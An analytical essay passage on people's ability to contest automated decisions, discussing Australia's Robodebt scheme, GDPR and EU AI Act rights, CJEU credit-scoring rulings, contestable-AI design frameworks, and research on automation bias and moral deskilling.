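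The critics still accept formal methods for helping people to debate, for training them in ethical reflection, and for carrying out a moral consensus that people reached openly and can keep challenging. Tools that translate models into plain language could help with debate. From a language model's translation, the carer could learn in a sentence or two what the kidney survival score counts and that it leaves out dependants. That would remove most of the difficulty of reading the notation. However, it would give her no say over whether the hospital uses the score, and she could not tell from the translation whether it was accurate. The critics propose that impartial bodies check that such explanations match the software.

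### A debt that people had to disprove

The formula behind Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, was simple enough to understand without a plain-language explanation. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview hosted by Australia's banking regulator, explains that the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a yearly total. A computer therefore spread that total evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had reported.

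Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year without claiming benefits, then claimed benefits for the other half while earning nothing. Averaging her income over the year would give A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the computer would calculate an overpayment of A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. That adds up to a debt of A$2,600, although she owed nothing. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, explained in The Conversation that the method assumed stable earnings all year. This assumption was especially likely to be wrong for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

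Robodebt treated an average as proof of a debt unless the person could disprove it, although an average might be a reasonable way to choose whose records to check. People had to find payslips or bank statements from jobs they had left years before, and if they did not reply, the department used the average. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that disadvantage, disability or distress left some people unable to respond. The government passed some of the debts to private collection agencies.

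People could appeal to a tribunal, and numerous first-level decisions rejected income averaging. But each decision settled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the department did not appeal them, so no higher body had to rule on the method. Victoria Legal Aid then took cases to the Federal Court. The department wiped out the debt in the first case, which left the judges little to decide. In the second, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was invalid, and the court declared that averaged income alone could not establish it. That month, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on that basis.

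The official figures measure different things. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. In 2020 the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts, and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero. A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

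Recipients with the documents and the energy could contest the verdict in their own case. But they could not get anyone to reconsider the rule that an average proves a debt until lawyers challenged it in a court whose ruling the government could not confine to one person. The royal commission then examined the authority behind the scheme, including how officials had approved it and dealt with legal warnings. The commission's final chapter, once sealed and now public, recommended investigations of politicians and public servants. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that these investigations are complete.

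Robodebt supports the critics' point about control more than their point about notation. Victims, public servants and lawyers understood the mistake and explained it for years, so a chatbot that translated the formula into plain language would have added little. Formalisation also helped in one respect, because the same explicit rule had produced all the debts and one successful challenge could undermine hundreds of thousands of them. If officials had guessed each person's income separately, many more people might have needed their own hearing.

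### What European law lets people contest

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. Article 22 prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own safeguards. Freiesleben and colleagues cite the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, who complain that the Regulation "barely articulated" the right to contest. For instance, Article 22 sets no standard for reviewers to use when judging an objection.

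The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many decisions. When a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation, the article applies only if the employee just rubber-stamped that recommendation, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA about her data. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said its clients made the actual decisions. On that view, nobody could have given her a full explanation, since SCHUFA had not made the decision and the lender did not know how the score worked. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.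 The CJEU (2023) ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

In the case behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment (2025), a phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which provided the assessment, told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. This explanation was easy to understand, but it contradicted the assessment that had led to the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. Although the company had told CK nothing more, the authority responsible for enforcing that ruling then refused to act.

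In 2025 the CJEU held that people like CK have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, so that they can contest the decision. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so sending a complex formula is not enough. The company need not disclose its full algorithm. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

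The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Huang and Grote found this kind of counterfactual explanation inefficient for detecting errors. CK might learn that she would have passed if she were five years older, and still not know whether the company had calculated her score correctly. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that to check it she would need the formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. Under the ruling, a regulator or court may have to do that checking for her.

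Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make using the output of AI systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes the article's central requirement, that whoever uses the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not give people a right to have the decision changed.

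Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, but left Article 86 unchanged. The right therefore formally applies before the classification it depends on, and the amendment does not settle whether anyone can use the right in the meantime. Systems already in use by December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that never redesigns its software might therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely. The Act may also not cover a scheme like Robodebt at all, because its drafters did not mean it to include software that only carries out rules written by people, an exclusion the GDPR does not have.

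| Right | What a person can demand | Level of contestation |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(1) | That a computer not decide alone, with exceptions | Authority, in part |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest the decision | Verdict |
| GDPR, Article 15 | An explanation of how the system used her data | Information about factors and perhaps weights, but no right to change them |
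| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Information only |

If a European hospital used a score like the American one, the carer could tell a human reviewer about her brother, and the reviewer might make an exception for her, but nobody would have to consider adding dependants to the list.

Other laws do constrain weights and vocabulary. The Age Discrimination Act helped to limit how far American kidney allocation could favour the young. German law forbids lenders to use a credit score calculated only from someone's address, and requires the other data to be demonstrably relevant to the prediction. However, the German court in the SCHUFA case doubted whether this provision was compatible with the GDPR. These laws work because a legislature has already decided that certain factors are suspect. Dependants are not among those factors,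 so the carer would have to campaign to change the policy.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that the law should require justification as well as explanation, with credit scoring as its example. A lender can explain that an applicant's career break lowered her score without saying why career breaks should count. A duty to justify the decision would give her more to dispute, though someone would still have to judge whether the justification was good enough.

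### Designing a system to receive objections

Designers can also build systems that give people ways to object. In "Contestable AI by design" (2023), Kars Alfrink and colleagues drew on earlier research to identify five useful features: safeguards against harmful behaviour, controls that let people adjust decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools for outside scrutiny. They also recommended practices for developers, such as involving people who disagree with one another during development and checking the system after release.

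Those later checks might have mattered most for Robodebt. The scheme already had an appeal process, but the department did not reconsider the rule when people won their appeals. If a set number of successful appeals had triggered a public review, averaging might have ended years earlier.

Alfrink and colleagues explored some of the practical difficulties in a separate study of camera cars, which photograph streets for a city. They made a video of an imaginary camera car whose decisions residents could dispute, and discussed it with 17 civil servants who worked with AI in a large European city. The civil servants questioned who would represent residents, how objections would connect to existing democratic bodies, and whether the city had the staff and skills to respond. These were problems the officials expected, as no resident had used the system to contest a real decision.

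In a 2023 experiment by Mireia Yurrita and colleagues, 267 participants read about loan decisions. The chance to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either judgement. These results are useful evidence about trust, but they do not show that contesting a wrong decision would get it corrected. A bank could make its procedure look fairer by offering appeals that almost never succeed.

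Aijaz (2026), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, proposes a framework for systems that claim to make moral decisions themselves. It offers five grounds for a challenge:

- Ethical: the decision causes harm, violates a right or duty, or breaks an ethical principle.
- Epistemological: the system used false, missing or biased information.
- Explainable: the system cannot give an adequate explanation.
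- Empirical: the decision has unintended results in practice, even if the information was correct.
- Evaluative: people cannot give feedback, intervene or override the system.

One of Aijaz's examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that mistakes an escaped pet turtle for a pest and harms it. The turtle's owner could complain about the harm on ethical grounds, about the mistake on epistemological grounds, and on explainability grounds if the robot could not account for what it did. The framework also records how far the effects spread, from one person to the whole world, and the stage of development at which the challenge comes. The challenger can turn these judgements into numbers and plot them on a chart to show how urgent the case is.

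The checklist could help the carer organise her case. She could argue that missing context about her brother is an epistemological fault and that ignoring him is unfair. But she would assign the urgency scores herself, since Aijaz sets no fixed standard for them, and the hospital could dispute her scores as easily as she disputes its formula. Aijaz reports no user study, so it is unclear whether the framework helps people make better objections or win. Aijaz acknowledges that challenges usually come after a system is in use, and that medicine and war may leave no time for them. Aijaz also accepts that a problem becomes easier to contest once it affects a community as well as an individual, as the people who disputed averaged debts one at a time had found.

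### Will anyone disagree with the computer?

A right to human review does little to help people if the reviewer habitually agrees with the computer. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could overrule the program, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The program may often have been right, or the clerks may have had too little time to check or been afraid of having to justify a change. We can't tell which from the low rate alone, so a person who wanted to prove that clerks were rubber-stamping the program's decisions would need more evidence.

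Experiments show that people can defer to a machine even when they have the information to correct it. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to flag certain events, the students using it responded correctly to only 59% of them, although their instruments showed what was happening. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

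Moral advice can have a similar effect. In a 2023 study, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The chatbot had given inconsistent answers, so some people read an argument for the sacrifice and others read one against it. Their judgements tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. About 80% said they would have given the same answer without it. The study used an early version of ChatGPT and artificial dilemmas, so it does not show how much a hospital committee would defer to current systems.

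People do not always defer to a computer's judgement. In nine studies published in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in areas such as medicine and law. American transplant staff departed from the computer's ranking for thousands of kidneys in one year. Incentives may explain part of the difference between them and the Polish clerks, since transplant staff are under pressure to place an organ quickly, while a clerk gained little by overruling the program. In both cases, the person affected by the decision had no power to override it.

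In a 2015 article, the philosopher Shannon Vallor raised a longer-term worry that she called "moral deskilling". When machines took over work that craftsmen had learned by practice, the skills declined. Vallor argues that moral skills also need practice, so people who hand over decisions about care or the use of force may lose the ability to make them well. A doctor who always lets a program decide whether to challenge a patient's refusal may become worse at hearing when the patient is frightened rather than firmly opposed. That doctor would also be poor at reviewing the program's mistakes. Vallor allows that technology could instead improve moral skills if designers built it to give people more practice.

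There is little direct evidence of moral deskilling, partly because there is no agreed measure of moral skill. The closest evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors, so changes in workload or patients may explain some of the fall. The result also may not carry over to moral judgement, because it is easier to check whether a doctor spotted a growth than whether someone judged a refusal correctly.

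A hospital could protect its staff's judgement by having them record their own view before they see the computer's score. A patient would then have a second opinion to compare with the score. In a 2021 experiment on decisions about nutrition, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made people think before accepting AI advice reduced overreliance more than explanations did. One of these designs asked people for their own answer first. Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.
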